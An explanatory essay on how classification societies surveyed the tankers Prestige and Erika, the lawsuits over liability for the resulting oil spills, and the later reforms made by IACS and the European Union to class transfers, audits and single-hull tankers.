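At the annual survey in Dubai in May 2002, the ABS surveyor did not enter any tanks. The rules required him to look inside ballast tanks next to heated cargo tanks. He asked the master whether the ship had cargo heating. Perhaps because of a language difficulty, he wrongly understood that it did not, and he recorded that answer. He also did not consult the survey file on board and relied on his memory of surveying the ship in 2000.

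His mistake caused him to miss the No. 2 aft tanks, but the hull failed in the No. 3 starboard tank, which he had no duty to enter. ABS listed it as a cargo tank, although it had served as a ballast tank until March 2001 and had carried oil only once since then. Oil leaves a protective film on steel, so the rules let cargo tanks go longer without inspection. If ABS had listed this one as a ballast tank, the rules would have required an inspection every year because its steel was bare.

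ABS had already noticed this weakness in its rules. Another tanker it classed, the *Castor*, suffered a major structural failure in December 2000. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), ABS investigated and concluded in October 2001 that older tankers' combined cargo and ballast tanks needed careful inspection every year. ABS had not yet put the change into effect when the *Prestige* reached Dubai seven months later.

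After the loss, ABS asked IACS to audit its surveys, with observers from the European Union, the International Maritime Organization and others. MarineLink reports that the IACS council knew of no "loopholes" that would compromise a survey. The Bahamas Maritime Authority largely accepted the audit and concluded that ABS had followed its own rules apart from a few discrepancies, none significantly linked to the failure.

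Both bodies had a stake in the matter, since ABS belonged to IACS and the Bahamas had authorised ABS to issue the ship's statutory certificates. Even if they were right about ABS, the result is troubling, because it means a competent surveyor could follow the rules and still not see the most heavily repaired tank on a 26-year-old ship for more than a year.

Other inspectors did not fill the gap. An inspector for ChevronTexaco passed the ship in March 2002. The Bahamas did not do its own annual inspection, due around December 2001. The master and chief officer looked into the No. 3 tanks twice that autumn and reported them in good condition, but they could not get close to most of the steel.

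### Six days off Galicia

On the afternoon of 13 November 2002, the *Prestige* was off Cape Finisterre with 76,972 tonnes of fuel oil when a large wave struck its starboard side. The crew heard a loud bang. The sea filled two empty tanks, and within about ten minutes the ship was leaning some 20 degrees. The Bahamas investigators estimated from the speed of the flooding that the hole in the hull was 6 to 12 square metres. The master flooded two tanks on the other side to bring the ship upright, which raised the bending load on the hull to 121 per cent of the normal maximum.

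The master asked the Spanish authorities for a place of refuge. They refused and ordered tugs to tow the ship out to sea. When a salvage team from the Dutch company Smit arrived the next day, officials would not fly the team to the ship until it signed an undertaking to move the *Prestige* 120 miles from the coast. The team boarded more than eight hours later than it could have. Its leader wanted to take the ship to sheltered water and pump the oil into another tanker, but the authorities refused again.

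Spanish officials believed the oil stopped flowing at 3°C, so they expected most of it to solidify if the ship sank in deep water. The true figure was closer to -3°C. As the tow went on, waves tore away the side of the damaged tank and then its deck. Portugal also kept the ship out of its waters. On 19 November the hull broke in two and sank in water 3,600 metres deep. De Bruyne puts the spill at 64,000 tons.

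The Bahamas Maritime Authority was certain that the ship could have reached shelter, and thought this could well have prevented the pollution of such a long coastline. The hull lasted six days in heavy seas, which supports the first claim, but the second is less certain. An expert whom Spain consulted during the emergency advised only that the cargo could not be transferred where the ship then was. He later told the investigators that the damaged ship lay too low in the water for a transfer to be practical even in shelter, though Smit's salvors disagreed.

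Nobody has established why the tank failed. The Bahamas investigators could not rule out corrosion, metal fatigue, stresses where new steel met old, or damage from the vessels that came alongside while the ship stored oil at St Petersburg that summer. French investigators suspected the bulkhead between the two flooded tanks, but the yard in Guangzhou had renewed the upper two thirds of it eighteen months earlier. Spain's lawyers later blamed a different bulkhead. This uncertainty made it hard to hold ABS responsible, because a claimant would have to show both that ABS surveyed the ship badly and that a better survey would have prevented the loss.

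### Whom the oil pollution treaty protects

Under the Civil Liability Convention, the victims of a tanker spill do not have to prove that the shipowner was at fault. In return, the owner can usually limit what it pays, and the victims cannot sue many of the other people involved. Lawyers call this restriction on whom victims can sue "channelling", because it directs claims to one party that must carry insurance. It also spares those others the cost of insuring the same spill.

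The 1992 version of the treaty protects the crew, charterers, managers, salvors, and the pilot or "any other person" who performs services for the ship without belonging to its crew. They lose the protection if they intended the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that such damage would probably result.

The list does not name classification societies. A survey is arguably a service for the ship, since the owner orders it and cannot trade without it. On a narrower reading, "any other person" covers only people who help to operate the ship, because the phrase follows "the pilot".

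Victims of the *Prestige* spill had good reason to look for another defendant, because the available compensation covered only a fraction of the damage. The owner's liability was limited to about €22.8 million, and the treaty's compensation fund brought the total available to about €171.5 million. Spain's Supreme Court later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion.

### Spain's suit against ABS

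Spain sued ABS in New York in May 2003. *ABS not responsible for the Prestige disaster* (2010), an article on a private international law website, puts the claim at $1 billion.

In January 2008 the trial court dismissed the case without deciding whether ABS had done anything wrong. According to *Spain Precluded from Bringing Oil Spill Case in U.S. Court* (Spigener, 2008), the judge accepted that ABS was an "other person" performing services for the ship, which brought it under the treaty. Because Spain had joined the treaty, it could bring pollution claims only in the courts of a member country, and the United States is not a member.

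This was an odd victory for ABS, because it relied on a treaty that the United States had never joined to block Spain's claim in an American court. But in June 2009 the appeals court revived both Spain's claim and ABS's counterclaims against Spain (IOPC Funds, 2009).

The trial court ruled for ABS again in August 2010, this time under American maritime law. It held that ABS owed Spain no duty, not even to avoid reckless conduct, because the two had no specific relationship before the accident. The judge considered the shipowner ultimately responsible for the ship. Spain's lawyer complained that the ruling gave classification societies "carte blanche".

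In August 2012 the Second Circuit upheld ABS's victory without deciding whether ABS owed Spain a duty. It held that even if ABS did, no reasonable jury could find that ABS had recklessly breached it by disregarding an obvious and unjustifiably high risk. The court also did not rule on liability for ordinary negligence, because Spain had conceded that classification societies should be exempt from it.

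Spain's choice of court had also narrowed its case. To have American law apply, Spain argued that the wrongful decisions were made at ABS's headquarters in Houston, so it could not win just by showing that surveyors in Guangzhou or Dubai had made mistakes.

Much of Spain's evidence concerned reforms that ABS had proposed. In February 2000, after the *Erika* sank, ABS announced that the leading societies needed to tighten their rules "immediately". It wanted annual inspections of ballast tanks on ships over fifteen years old, two surveyors at each major survey of an older ship, and computer analysis of metal fatigue. The other societies rejected some of the proposals and delayed or weakened others, and ABS did not go ahead alone.

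The court found no evidence that surveys without these measures were obviously dangerous. It also noted that the proposed rule on ballast tanks would not have covered the tank that failed.

It did not examine why ABS waited for the other societies. Competition is a likely reason, since a society that imposes a costly rule alone gives owners a reason to leave. If so, competition between societies harmed the *Prestige* even though its owner never switched societies.

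Spain also alleged that ABS had ignored specific warnings. An ABS subsidiary had run its fatigue software, SafeHull, on two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige* and found areas prone to fatigue and corrosion. ABS did not pass the results to the *Prestige*'s surveyors. The court replied that fatigue depends on where a ship sails and what it carries, and that Spain had not shown that the three ships had similar service histories.

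A former master of the *Prestige*, Efstratios Kostazos, allegedly faxed ABS in August 2002 to report grave structural problems and ask for an emergency inspection. ABS denied receiving and ignoring such a warning. The fax was addressed to the subsidiary that sold the fatigue software, and Spain could not show that the fax reached ABS's own managers or that the law should treat the subsidiary's knowledge as theirs.

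In 1997 ABS had already put the *Prestige* on an internal watch list of ships that ports had detained more than once, although the Bahamas investigators' list of European and American inspections shows no detentions. In 1998 a surveyor advised downgrading the listed condition of some ballast tanks, which would have led to annual inspections of them, but ABS did not act. In 2000, according to Spain, supervisors in Dubai failed to support a surveyor in a dispute with the ship's operators over its condition. The court considered this evidence, even taken together, too weak to show recklessness.

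Under this standard, a society can be less exposed to liability if it knows less. ABS's headquarters renewed the ship's class in May 2001, a day after receiving summaries of the survey reports, without waiting for the full thickness measurements. Spain argued that the full report would have revealed a poor survey. But a manager who had read the full report and renewed the class anyway would have been easier to accuse of recklessness than one who had read only a summary.

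### The French judgments over the Erika

Less than a month after ABS won in New York, France's highest court upheld RINA's conviction over the *Erika*. The case had begun as a criminal prosecution in Paris, and the victims joined it to claim damages.

In January 2008 the criminal court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, the shipowner's representative and the ship's manager of causing pollution. It found that RINA had carelessly renewed the ship's class after an inspection below professional standards, and that Total had been careless in checking the ship before hiring it. RINA and Total were each fined €375,000, and the court ordered the four defendants to pay about €192 million in damages between them.

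The Paris appeal court upheld the convictions in March 2010 and raised the damages to about €200 million. It held that Total had in effect chartered the ship, so the treaty's channelling rule protected it from paying damages unless it had been reckless, and the court thought it had not been. The rule did not protect RINA, because the court did not count classification as a service for the ship in the treaty's sense. Two years earlier, a New York judge had decided that ABS's classification work did count.

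In September 2012, the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, found that RINA and Total had both been reckless and had known that damage would probably result. The treaty therefore could not protect either of them from the claim for damages, whether or not a classification society can normally rely on it.

The facts partly explain why RINA lost and ABS won. RINA's surveyor saw thinning steel in the *Erika*'s tanks three weeks before it sank and let the ship sail, while the last ABS surveyor never entered the *Prestige*'s tanks. French investigators also had a fairly clear account of why the *Erika* failed, and the French court did not need to trace the fault to a distant headquarters. Still, the two outcomes give surveyors an awkward incentive, because finding corrosion and tolerating it carries more legal risk than failing to look.

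### Cargo owners and passengers

The treaty covers only oil pollution. Ordinary law determines whether cargo owners and passengers can sue the classification society when a ship sinks.

The leading English case, *The Nicholas H*, began in 1986 when cracks appeared in the hull of a ship carrying lead and zinc. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first called for permanent repairs, which would have required a dry dock. The owner objected, and the surveyor agreed to temporary welding. The ship sailed and sank within days. The cargo was worth about $6 million, but the shipowner could limit its liability and settled for $500,000, so the cargo's owners sued the society for the rest.

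In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claim by four votes to one. The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that the loss was foreseeable, but held that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to make the society pay. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, each with their own insurance. If societies were liable too, they would need a further layer of insurance and would pass its cost on to shipowners. The majority also feared that societies might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.

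In 1878 an English judge held that a society's main duty was to the public who relied on its classification. After *The Nicholas H*, cargo owners who relied on a ship's classification had no practical way to enforce that duty in England. Lord Lloyd, who dissented in that case, thought that a surveyor who controlled whether a damaged ship sailed should be responsible for its cargo.

Societies act for a government when they issue statutory certificates, so they may also be able to claim the immunity that governments generally have from suit in foreign courts. The ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98*, which RINA had certified for Panama, sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and relatives of the victims sued RINA in Genoa, and RINA argued that it was immune.

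The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in May 2020 that RINA was not immune merely because it had acted for Panama. Immunity would apply only if RINA had exercised public powers. The court indicated that checking a ship against fixed technical standards, for a fee and under a contract with the owner, did not normally involve such powers, but it left the final decision on immunity to the Italian court. The ruling made it easier for victims to get a hearing in Europe, but did not decide whether RINA had been at fault.

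### Would liability make surveys better?

De Bruyne argues that the threat of damages should make societies more careful, because they would weigh the cost of an accident when deciding how thoroughly to survey a ship. He expects this to work better on societies than on drivers, for example, because drivers already avoid crashes for their own safety, and a society is a professional body that can calculate its risks.

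The evidence De Bruyne cites comes from other fields. One study of American hospitals found that preventable harm to patients increased after states capped malpractice damages. Other studies found that liability had little effect on behaviour, and De Bruyne accepts that it deters less than simple economic models predict. He also warns that a classification society's work for governments can undermine this deterrent.

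Critics reply that a society's fees are tiny compared with the damage a ship can do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a society classes 10,000 ships and, as in the earlier example, earns $50,000 profit on each over a five-year survey cycle. With an ordinary survey, each ship has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 billion spill because the surveyor missed a defect. Extra measurements would cost the society $20,000 a ship and halve that chance.

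| Most the society must pay for a spill | Expected damages per ship, ordinary survey | Expected damages plus extra measurements | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $20,000 | Ordinary survey |
| $10 million | $1,000 | $20,500 | Ordinary survey |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $70,000 | Extra measurements |

The extra measurements cost $20,000 and prevent an average of $50,000 in damage, so they are worth making. But the society would make them voluntarily only if the limit on its liability were at least $400 million, because below that they would cost it more than they saved it.

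With liability on that scale, the society's expected cost of $70,000 a ship would exceed its profit even if it surveyed carefully, so it would have to raise its fees by more than $20,000. One spill would also cost twice what the society earned from the whole fleet in five years, so it would need insurance. If insurers refused, or if rivals in other countries faced no such claims and kept their fees low, the society might stop classing old tankers. Their owners would then probably turn to societies with fewer assets that a court could seize.

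European Union law lets member states agree a limit on liability with the societies that certify their ships. A limit makes insurance easier to find but weakens the incentive. Difficulty in proving fault weakens it further. In the example, if victims could prove the society's fault in fewer than four out of ten such spills, the extra measurements would cost the society more than they saved it, even with unlimited liability. Fault can be hard to prove when, as with the *Prestige*, the wreck lies 3,600 metres down.

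RINA survived the *Erika* judgments, so a large award does not necessarily destroy a society. However, Total had already paid many of the victims, and the damages were less than a seventh of what Spain's courts later awarded over the *Prestige*. Some liability still seems better than none, because a society that never pays damages risks only its reputation and its recognition by governments. The example suggests that liability works best when every competing society faces it and when the limit is high enough to matter but low enough to insure.

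### The club that did not have to pay

Spain also pursued the *Prestige*'s insurer, the London P&I Club. According to the law firm HFW, the club covered the ship's owners and managers for up to $1 billion. But its policy contained a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the club owed nothing until its members had paid their full liability from their own funds.

An owner must pay a debt before it can claim on its club, so an owner that owes a fishing village $5 million and has only $100,000 never acquires a claim. The village gets nothing from a policy that covers this kind of damage. Clubs defend this pay-first clause on the grounds that a mutual insurer promises to reimburse its members, not to compensate strangers. The House of Lords upheld such clauses in 1990. A British Act of 2010 overrides them for most kinds of insurance once the insured is insolvent, but in marine insurance it does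 so only for death and personal injury claims.

The oil pollution treaty also overrides the clause, but only up to the owner's liability limit. The club deposited that sum, about €22.8 million, with a Spanish court in 2003. Since then, the dispute has been over the damages above it.

Spain made its claim in the criminal case against the ship's master, Apostolos Mangouras. A court in Galicia acquitted him of the pollution charge in 2013, but Spain's Supreme Court convicted him in 2016 of recklessly damaging the environment. The Bahamas investigators had called his conduct after most of the crew left "exemplary". Insurance Journal's *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill* (2018) reports that the court ordered him and the club to pay more than €1.5 billion to Spain, France, Galicia and 269 other claimants. In March 2019 a Spanish court allowed Spain and France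 to seek €855 million of this from the club, whose liability was capped at the $1 billion policy limit.

The club had meanwhile gone to arbitration in London, as its policy required for any dispute. According to the UK Supreme Court's case summary, *The Kingdom of Spain and another (Respondents) v The London Steam-Ship Owners'*, the arbitrator held in February 2013 that Spain and France had to arbitrate any claim under the policy, although neither had signed it. He also held that the club owed them nothing until the owners had paid. The English High Court then allowed the club to enforce this award like a court judgment.

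Spain therefore had a Spanish judgment for €855 million, while the club had an English judgment that it owed nothing. Spain asked the English courts to register its judgment under European Union rules that still applied in Britain at the time. The High Court referred the conflict to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in June 2022 that the London arbitration "cannot block the recognition of the Spanish judgment" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

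The High Court in London refused to register the Spanish judgment despite the European ruling. The judge decided that the ruling covered the English judgment based on the arbitrator's award, but not the award itself. Because the award had already settled that the club owed nothing, he held that registering a contradictory judgment would offend English public policy. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024). In May 2025, the UK Supreme Court refused Spain permission to appeal because it had no jurisdiction to hear a second appeal (*The Kingdom of Spain (Appellant) v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance*).

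By then the club was claiming money from Spain and France. In early 2023, arbitrators in two further cases found that both states had broken their duty to arbitrate by suing in Spain, and owed the club compensation. The High Court agreed that arbitrators could award compensation against a state on this basis, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and set the awards aside.

The club took that question to the UK Supreme Court, which heard the case in June 2026. González (2026), in *Vuelve el bumerán del Prestige*, reports that the club wanted €855 million from Spain, the sum Spain had been claiming from it. The club wanted to protect itself if Spain and France tried to sue in yet another country.

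On 28 October 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the club. González (2026), in *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige*, reports that Spain can no longer collect the €855 million in London and may have to pay millions in compensation. Law360's *Insurers Gain Route To 'Neutralize' Hostile Foreign Judgments* describes the ruling as better protecting London insurers against claimants who ignore arbitration clauses and sue abroad.

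The English rulings do not cancel the Spanish judgment, so Spain could still look for the club's assets in other countries. If Spain collected from any, the club might be able to recover the money from Spain through the compensation. Atlántico's *El Supremo británico reconoce el derecho de la aseguradora del Prestige* (2026) reports that the court did not set the amount of compensation.

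## What the classification societies and the European Union changed

The courts took more than a decade to decide who should pay for the *Erika*, and even longer for the *Prestige*. The classification societies began changing their rules within ten weeks of the *Erika*'s sinking, and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its first plans in March 2000. The reforms were extensive, but shipowners still choose and pay their classification society.

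### The transfer agreement of 1998

IACS members already had a Transfer of Class Agreement when the *Erika* moved from Bureau Veritas to RINA in June 1998. According to CPEM, the agreement required the new society to accept the repairs and checks the old one had ordered, and then report back. The old society therefore had to disclose those orders, and the new one had to enforce them. The Motorship reports that both societies said they had followed IACS's rules.

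If they had, the rules were loose. RINA took over the ship when it entered the repair yard, so RINA decided how much new steel was enough for a customer it had just won. Bureau Veritas had found the ballast tanks unacceptable a year earlier, but it had no say in whether the finished repairs were adequate. Apparently it did not have to hand over its complete file either.

### What the rules require now

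IACS has revised its transfer procedure eleven times since 2009, and the latest version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025). These clauses matter most to an owner who wants to avoid repairs:

- The new society must tell the old one about the owner's request within two working days. The old society then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and conditions of class.
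- If the ship is fifteen or older, the old society must complete all overdue surveys and clear all overdue conditions of class before the new society lets the ship trade. On a younger ship the new society may do this itself, to the old society's specification.
- Conditions of class that are not yet due move with the ship. The new society must list them with its certificate, which stays valid only if the owner meets them on time.
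- The new society must survey the ship itself, even if every earlier survey is up to date. For a ship under five years old, an annual survey is enough. From the age of twenty, the survey must have the scope of a special survey.
- The old society must hand over its survey records within a month, including thickness measurements from the last special survey. Societies that classed the ship earlier must do the same if the new society asks.
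- The flag state has three working days to give instructions before the new society issues a certificate.

The rule for ships aged fifteen years and over addresses class-hopping most directly. It leaves oversight of overdue repairs to the society losing the customer, which has less to gain by being lenient. The duty to share records probably dates from 2001, since IACS still refers to records from transfers made after 1 July of that year.

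### One old tanker under both versions

Suppose a classification society ordered the owner of a 22-year-old tanker to replace a corroded frame by 1 March. The owner still hasn't replaced it on 10 March, when he asks another society to class the ship. The first society also ordered new measurements in a ballast tank by 1 September. A bulkhead elsewhere in the ship is badly corroded, but nobody has noticed.

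| | Transfer in 1998 | Transfer now |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, overdue since 1 March | The new society could supervise the repair | The old society must clear the repair before the new one lets the ship trade |
| Measurements due by 1 September | The new society took over the order | The new society takes over the order and lists it with the certificate |
| Earlier thickness readings | The new society might not receive them | The old society sends them within a month |
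| Corroded bulkhead | The new surveyor might find it | The new surveyor might find it, in a survey as wide as a special survey |

An owner can no longer escape an overdue repair by moving to another IACS member, but can still benefit from moving before the repair is due. David Moorhouse, then head of Lloyd's Register, gave an example in MarineLink's *ABS, DNV, LR Take Action* (2001). His surveyors had told the owner of a 25-year-old ship that it needed four major repairs, and within an hour the owner gave notice of a transfer. If those repairs were not yet due, today's IACS rules would still allow the transfer. The new society would take over the list of repairs, but its own surveyor would judge the work.

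Liberia has closed this gap for ships that join its register or are already on it. Since September 2025, the Liberia Maritime Authority's *Change of Class* (2025) has required the old society to close every condition of class before the transfer, overdue or not, whatever the ship's age. The owner can postpone a condition only with Liberia's permission.

The new rules might not have changed who surveyed the *Erika*. The old society remains responsible for a survey only if it was already overdue when the new society asked about the ship's status. The *Erika*'s special survey fell due on 4 June 1998, so if RINA had asked in May, it could still have done the survey itself. RINA also carried out a full special survey, which is all the present rule on entry surveys would have required.

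Some smaller gaps remain. The ship can start trading on an interim certificate before the new society has received or reviewed the full records. If the old society does not reply within three working days, the new one may rely on the owner's copy of the ship's status. The new society can also accept a ship with missing drawings if it has made a good-faith effort to get them and records its reasons. Drawings were missing after the *Erika*'s transfer, and IACS notes that the European Commission recently raised the same problem on passenger ships. Since January 2026, an owner moving a passenger ship to a new society has had to supply the ship's fire-protection plans.

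The procedure also binds only societies in IACS's quality scheme. An owner can still switch to a society outside the scheme, and the main checks on that move come from insurers, charterers and port states.

French charterers adopted a blunter rule, based on how long a society had classed a ship. In early 2000, MarineLink reported that oil companies including TotalFina, BP and Shell had signed a charter under which they would accept a ship over fourteen years old only if the same society had classed it for two years. The *Erika* had been with RINA for less than eighteen months when it left Dunkirk, so Total could not have hired it under this rule. The rule penalises owners for changing society without anyone having to prove why they moved, but it also penalises those who move for innocent reasons.

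### Stricter surveys of old tankers

IACS held a special meeting in Hamburg on 16 February 2000 and agreed to tighten surveys of tankers over fifteen years old. The European Commission's *On the Safety of the Seaborne Oil Trade* (2000) lists the measures, which included a tougher intermediate survey and annual checks of ballast tanks next to heated cargo tanks.

This described the *Erika*'s No. 2 tanks almost exactly, but it did not prevent the loss of the *Prestige*, because the tank that failed was officially designated a cargo tank.

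Lloyd's Register, ABS and the Norwegian society DNV, three of IACS's ten members, thought the association was moving too slowly, and in March 2001 they announced ten measures of their own. They would send two surveyors to ships over fifteen years old, share information about ships' structures, and stop owners from switching societies to avoid repairs. Moorhouse told reporters that working through IACS's committees was "like pushing treacle up a hill". He accepted that the three might lose some business, because owners could still go to the other seven members. But acting together at least stopped owners from playing the three off against one another.

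IACS also now has two procedures covering the firms that measure steel thickness. The owner usually hires the firm, so the firm has the same reason as a classification society to keep the owner happy. One procedure controls the measurements, and the other has a society tell the others when it cancels a firm's approval. This makes it harder for a careless firm to find work with another society, but it does not address the main failure in the *Erika*'s last weeks, when the surveyor let the ship sail before anyone had taken the measurements.

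Another IACS scheme warns members about serious hull failures. Such warnings about sister ships could have prompted RINA to inspect the same tanks on the *Erika* more closely.

RINA also reviewed its own fleet. MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000) reports that RINA withdrew class from 22 ships in the first three months of 2000 because their owners could not or would not meet its standards. The ships totalled 394,100 gross tons and included six oil tankers and two bulk carriers, all more than 25 years old.

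RINA lost fees by removing the 22 ships from class, which makes the removals more convincing than a promise to do better. The removals also suggest that its ordinary surveys had been too lenient, since all 22 ships had been in class until then. Their owners could still look for another society.

### Common rules for new hulls

Before 2006 a shipyard could choose the society whose rules required the least steel. IACS's Common Structural Rules removed much of that choice by setting minimum requirements for the hulls of double-hull oil tankers and bulk carriers ordered from 1 April 2006, although a society may demand more. According to IACS (2025), the association adopted common rules covering both types of ship in 2013–14 and submitted them to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for verification.

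The common rules also help when a ship changes society. The owner must give the new society plans showing each part's original thickness and the thickness at which it needs replacing. The limit therefore stays the same when the ship moves, and an owner gains little by looking for a society that tolerates thinner plates. For older designs, the previous society only has to tell the new one what limits it applied.

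Common rules can't ensure that a surveyor measures the right plate. They also apply only to newly ordered ships, so they came too late for ships like the *Erika* and *Prestige*.

### Who audits the societies

IACS checks its members through its Quality System Certification Scheme. To pass, a society must meet international standards for quality management and for inspection bodies, and follow IACS's own technical and procedural rules. The scheme can detect when a society skips its procedures or sends out untrained surveyors.

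IACS used to run these audits itself. Its own company employed the auditors, and the chairman of its council, a post that rotates among the members, signed the statement of compliance. In 2009 IACS agreed to hand the work to outside certification bodies by January 2011.

This made the audits more independent, but each society chooses its own auditor. The auditor therefore has a milder version of the problem that the society has with shipowners. Audits are also better at checking whether surveyors followed the procedure than whether the procedure was good enough. According to the audit that ABS requested after the *Prestige* sank, ABS surveyors had mostly followed the rules.

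### The competition case against IACS

The outside audits resulted from a competition case. Some insurers accepted only certificates from IACS members, so a society outside the association could survey ships carefully and still struggle to attract owners. IACS's ten members decided whether such a society could join, and they competed with it for business.

The European Commission investigated whether this broke the EU's ban on restrictive agreements between companies. Its *Commission paves way for more competition in ship classification market* (2009) sets out its concerns that IACS might have kept other societies out of the association and the working groups that wrote its technical rules, and denied them the background documents that explained those rules. Without the documents, a society would find it harder to apply the rules correctly, and so harder to show that it deserved to join.

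The Commission sent IACS a preliminary assessment in May 2009. IACS disagreed with it but offered to change its practices (European Commission, 2009). On 14 October the Commission made the promised changes legally binding for five years and closed the case without deciding whether IACS had broken the law. If IACS broke a promise, the Commission could fine it up to 10 per cent of its turnover without having to prove a breach of competition law.

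IACS's *Case COMP/39416 Ship Classification* contains the promises in full. IACS created a single class of membership with ten published criteria. An applicant must publish its own rules, have enough surveyors and technical staff for its fleet, stay independent of shipowners and shipbuilders, and pass the quality scheme. IACS must give written reasons for rejecting, suspending or expelling a society, and the society can appeal to a board of independent adjudicators.

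Societies outside IACS also gained rights without having to join:

- They can comment on planned rules through an online forum and send their own staff to the working groups, where they must receive the same information as members.
- They can read all of IACS's rules and background documents, and copy the rules into their own without paying.
- They can ask an outside body to audit them against the quality scheme.

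Türk Loydu, the Turkish society, used the right to copy IACS's rules before it joined IACS. Its procedures (Türk Loydu, 2021) include the rules on transfers and on thickness-measurement firms.

Joining remained difficult. An application could take thirteen months if each stage ran to its deadline, and the recommendation came from a panel of three council members, all from competing societies. An applicant also needed extensive experience of assessing new ships, which is a reasonable safety requirement, but owners and shipyards have little reason to give such work to a society if insurers may not accept its certificate.

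Few outsiders seem to have helped write the rules for ships that change classification society. IACS records that no non-member took part in any of nine revisions and corrections to the transfer procedure between 2015 and 2024. This may be because sending staff to meetings is expensive, or because few outsiders were interested in fairly technical changes. Anyone can now read why IACS made each change, though, which was not possible for many of its rules before 2008.

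IACS had always argued that cooperation between its members served safety, according to Agence Europe's *Commission accepts IACS' pledges on ship classification* (2009). That is a good argument, because societies that agree on a minimum can't undercut one another by going below it. But the same agreement can keep out a rival that meets the minimum. The Commission left the common rules in place and opened up both the rule-writing process and IACS membership. The Commission did nothing to reward a society for being stricter than the minimum.

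### EU control of the societies

EU recognition of classification societies did not protect France from the *Erika* oil spill. A European Commission list (1998) shows that Bureau Veritas and RINA were both recognised in June 1998, the month the ship transferred from one to the other. Individual member states granted recognition without any common check beforehand, and keeping it did not depend on a society's safety record.

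In March 2000 the European Commission wrote that classification societies varied in quality, and that some reportedly applied different standards depending on the client or the flag. It blamed this largely on commercial pressure. It proposed to grant, suspend and withdraw recognition itself, to require societies to have a good safety record, and to make a society pass on a ship's complete history when the owner moved the ship to another society. Member states adopted much of this in 2001, and the EU replaced it with a stronger regulation and a companion directive in 2009.

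The regulation covers every ship that a recognised society classes, whatever its flag (European Commission, 2016). A society that wants to certify ships for EU flags must therefore also maintain its standards on a tanker registered in Panama.

The Commission must assess each recognised society at least every two years. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) inspects the societies' offices, including local ones, on the Commission's behalf. In October 2025 its inspectors visited the Shanghai site offices of RINA, the China Classification Society and Lloyd's Register within a ten-day period, according to EMSA (2026). The agency usually sends its final report to the Commission, the society and the member state four to five months after a visit. Its public list of visits gives only places and dates, so an insurer can't use it to compare the societies.

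If a society falls short, the European Commission can order it to correct the problem and can then fine it. The fines can't exceed 5 per cent of the society's average annual turnover from the work the regulation covers. For a society with $200 million of such turnover, about what ABS expected to earn in total in 2000, the maximum would be $10 million. The Commission describes fines as a more flexible response than withdrawing recognition, which it can do after serious or repeated failures. It can also withdraw recognition from a society that tries to insure itself against the fines. Otherwise an insurer could pay them, and the society would have less reason to improve.

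Few clear examples exist of the European Commission restraining a society. One is the Hellenic Register of Shipping, whose 1998 recognition applied only in Greece. The Commission explains that such limited recognition let a society that met all but two sets of criteria gain experience for a fixed time. In 2004, Greece and Cyprus both asked for the Hellenic Register's recognition to be extended. The limited recognition kept a less established society under supervision, but it is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a large one.

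Withdrawing recognition from a large society would also hurt its customers. When some societies risked losing recognition because of Brexit, the European Commission warned that most of the remaining member states had authorised them to inspect their ships, and that shipowners might have to move to flags outside the EU. Owners would face the same risk if the Commission withdrew recognition as a punishment. Both shipowners and flag states would have reasons to object, so the threat of withdrawal is less believable for the largest societies.

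The 2009 directive also sets minimum liability terms between a flag state and the society that works for it. If a court orders the state to compensate victims because of the society's negligence, the state can recover money from the society. Their contract may cap the amount, but at no less than €4 million for death and injury and €2 million for damage to property. There is no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. These terms protect the flag state more than the victims, who must first win against the state. The property minimum is also only about 1% of what the French courts awarded over the *Erika*, which was roughly €200 million.

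Finally, the regulation required recognised societies to set up an independent body to assess and certify their quality systems. In the competition case, IACS promised to work towards using the same basic requirements in its own scheme. The body addresses the weakness of societies auditing themselves, although the societies also have to maintain it.

The Commission had identified commercial pressure as a cause of poor surveys. These measures gave a society more to lose if it yielded to an owner, but they left the choice of society with the owner and did not change who paid the fee.

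### Removing single-hull tankers

The phase-out of single-hull tankers relied much less on surveyors. In a single-hull ship, one layer of steel separates the oil from the sea. A double hull adds a second layer with a gap between the two, so damage from a modest collision or grounding may not reach the cargo.

The United States required double hulls in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. International rules followed in 1992, according to IMO's *Tanker safety*. They applied to new tankers of 5,000 deadweight tons or more ordered after 6 July 1993, and to existing tankers as they aged. On 1 January 2000, only 1,333 of the world's 6,410 tankers had double hulls.

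In 2000 the Commission worried that old tankers banned from American ports would move to Europe. It proposed dates close to the American ones.

| Type of single-hull tanker | United States | International rules in 2000 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, without protective ballast tanks | 2010 | 2007–2012 | 2005 |
| Large, with ballast tanks partly protecting the cargo | 2010 or 2015 | 2026 | 2010 |
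| Below the international size limit | 2015 | No date | 2015 |

After the *Prestige* sank, the EU and the IMO brought the final dates forward again, to 2005 for the first type and 2010 for the other two, with some exceptions. From October 2003 the EU also barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy fuel oil from its ports. The ban would not have stopped the *Prestige* from carrying its cargo past Spain on its way elsewhere.

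A shipowner cannot easily evade a fixed retirement date by changing classification society, because the date depends on when the ship was built and not on a surveyor's judgement of its condition. The disadvantage is that well-maintained ships must be retired too. The Commission considered this acceptable. It cited an American estimate that double hulls added about 10 cents to the cost of transporting a barrel of oil, and expected the price of oil products to rise by less than 1 per cent.

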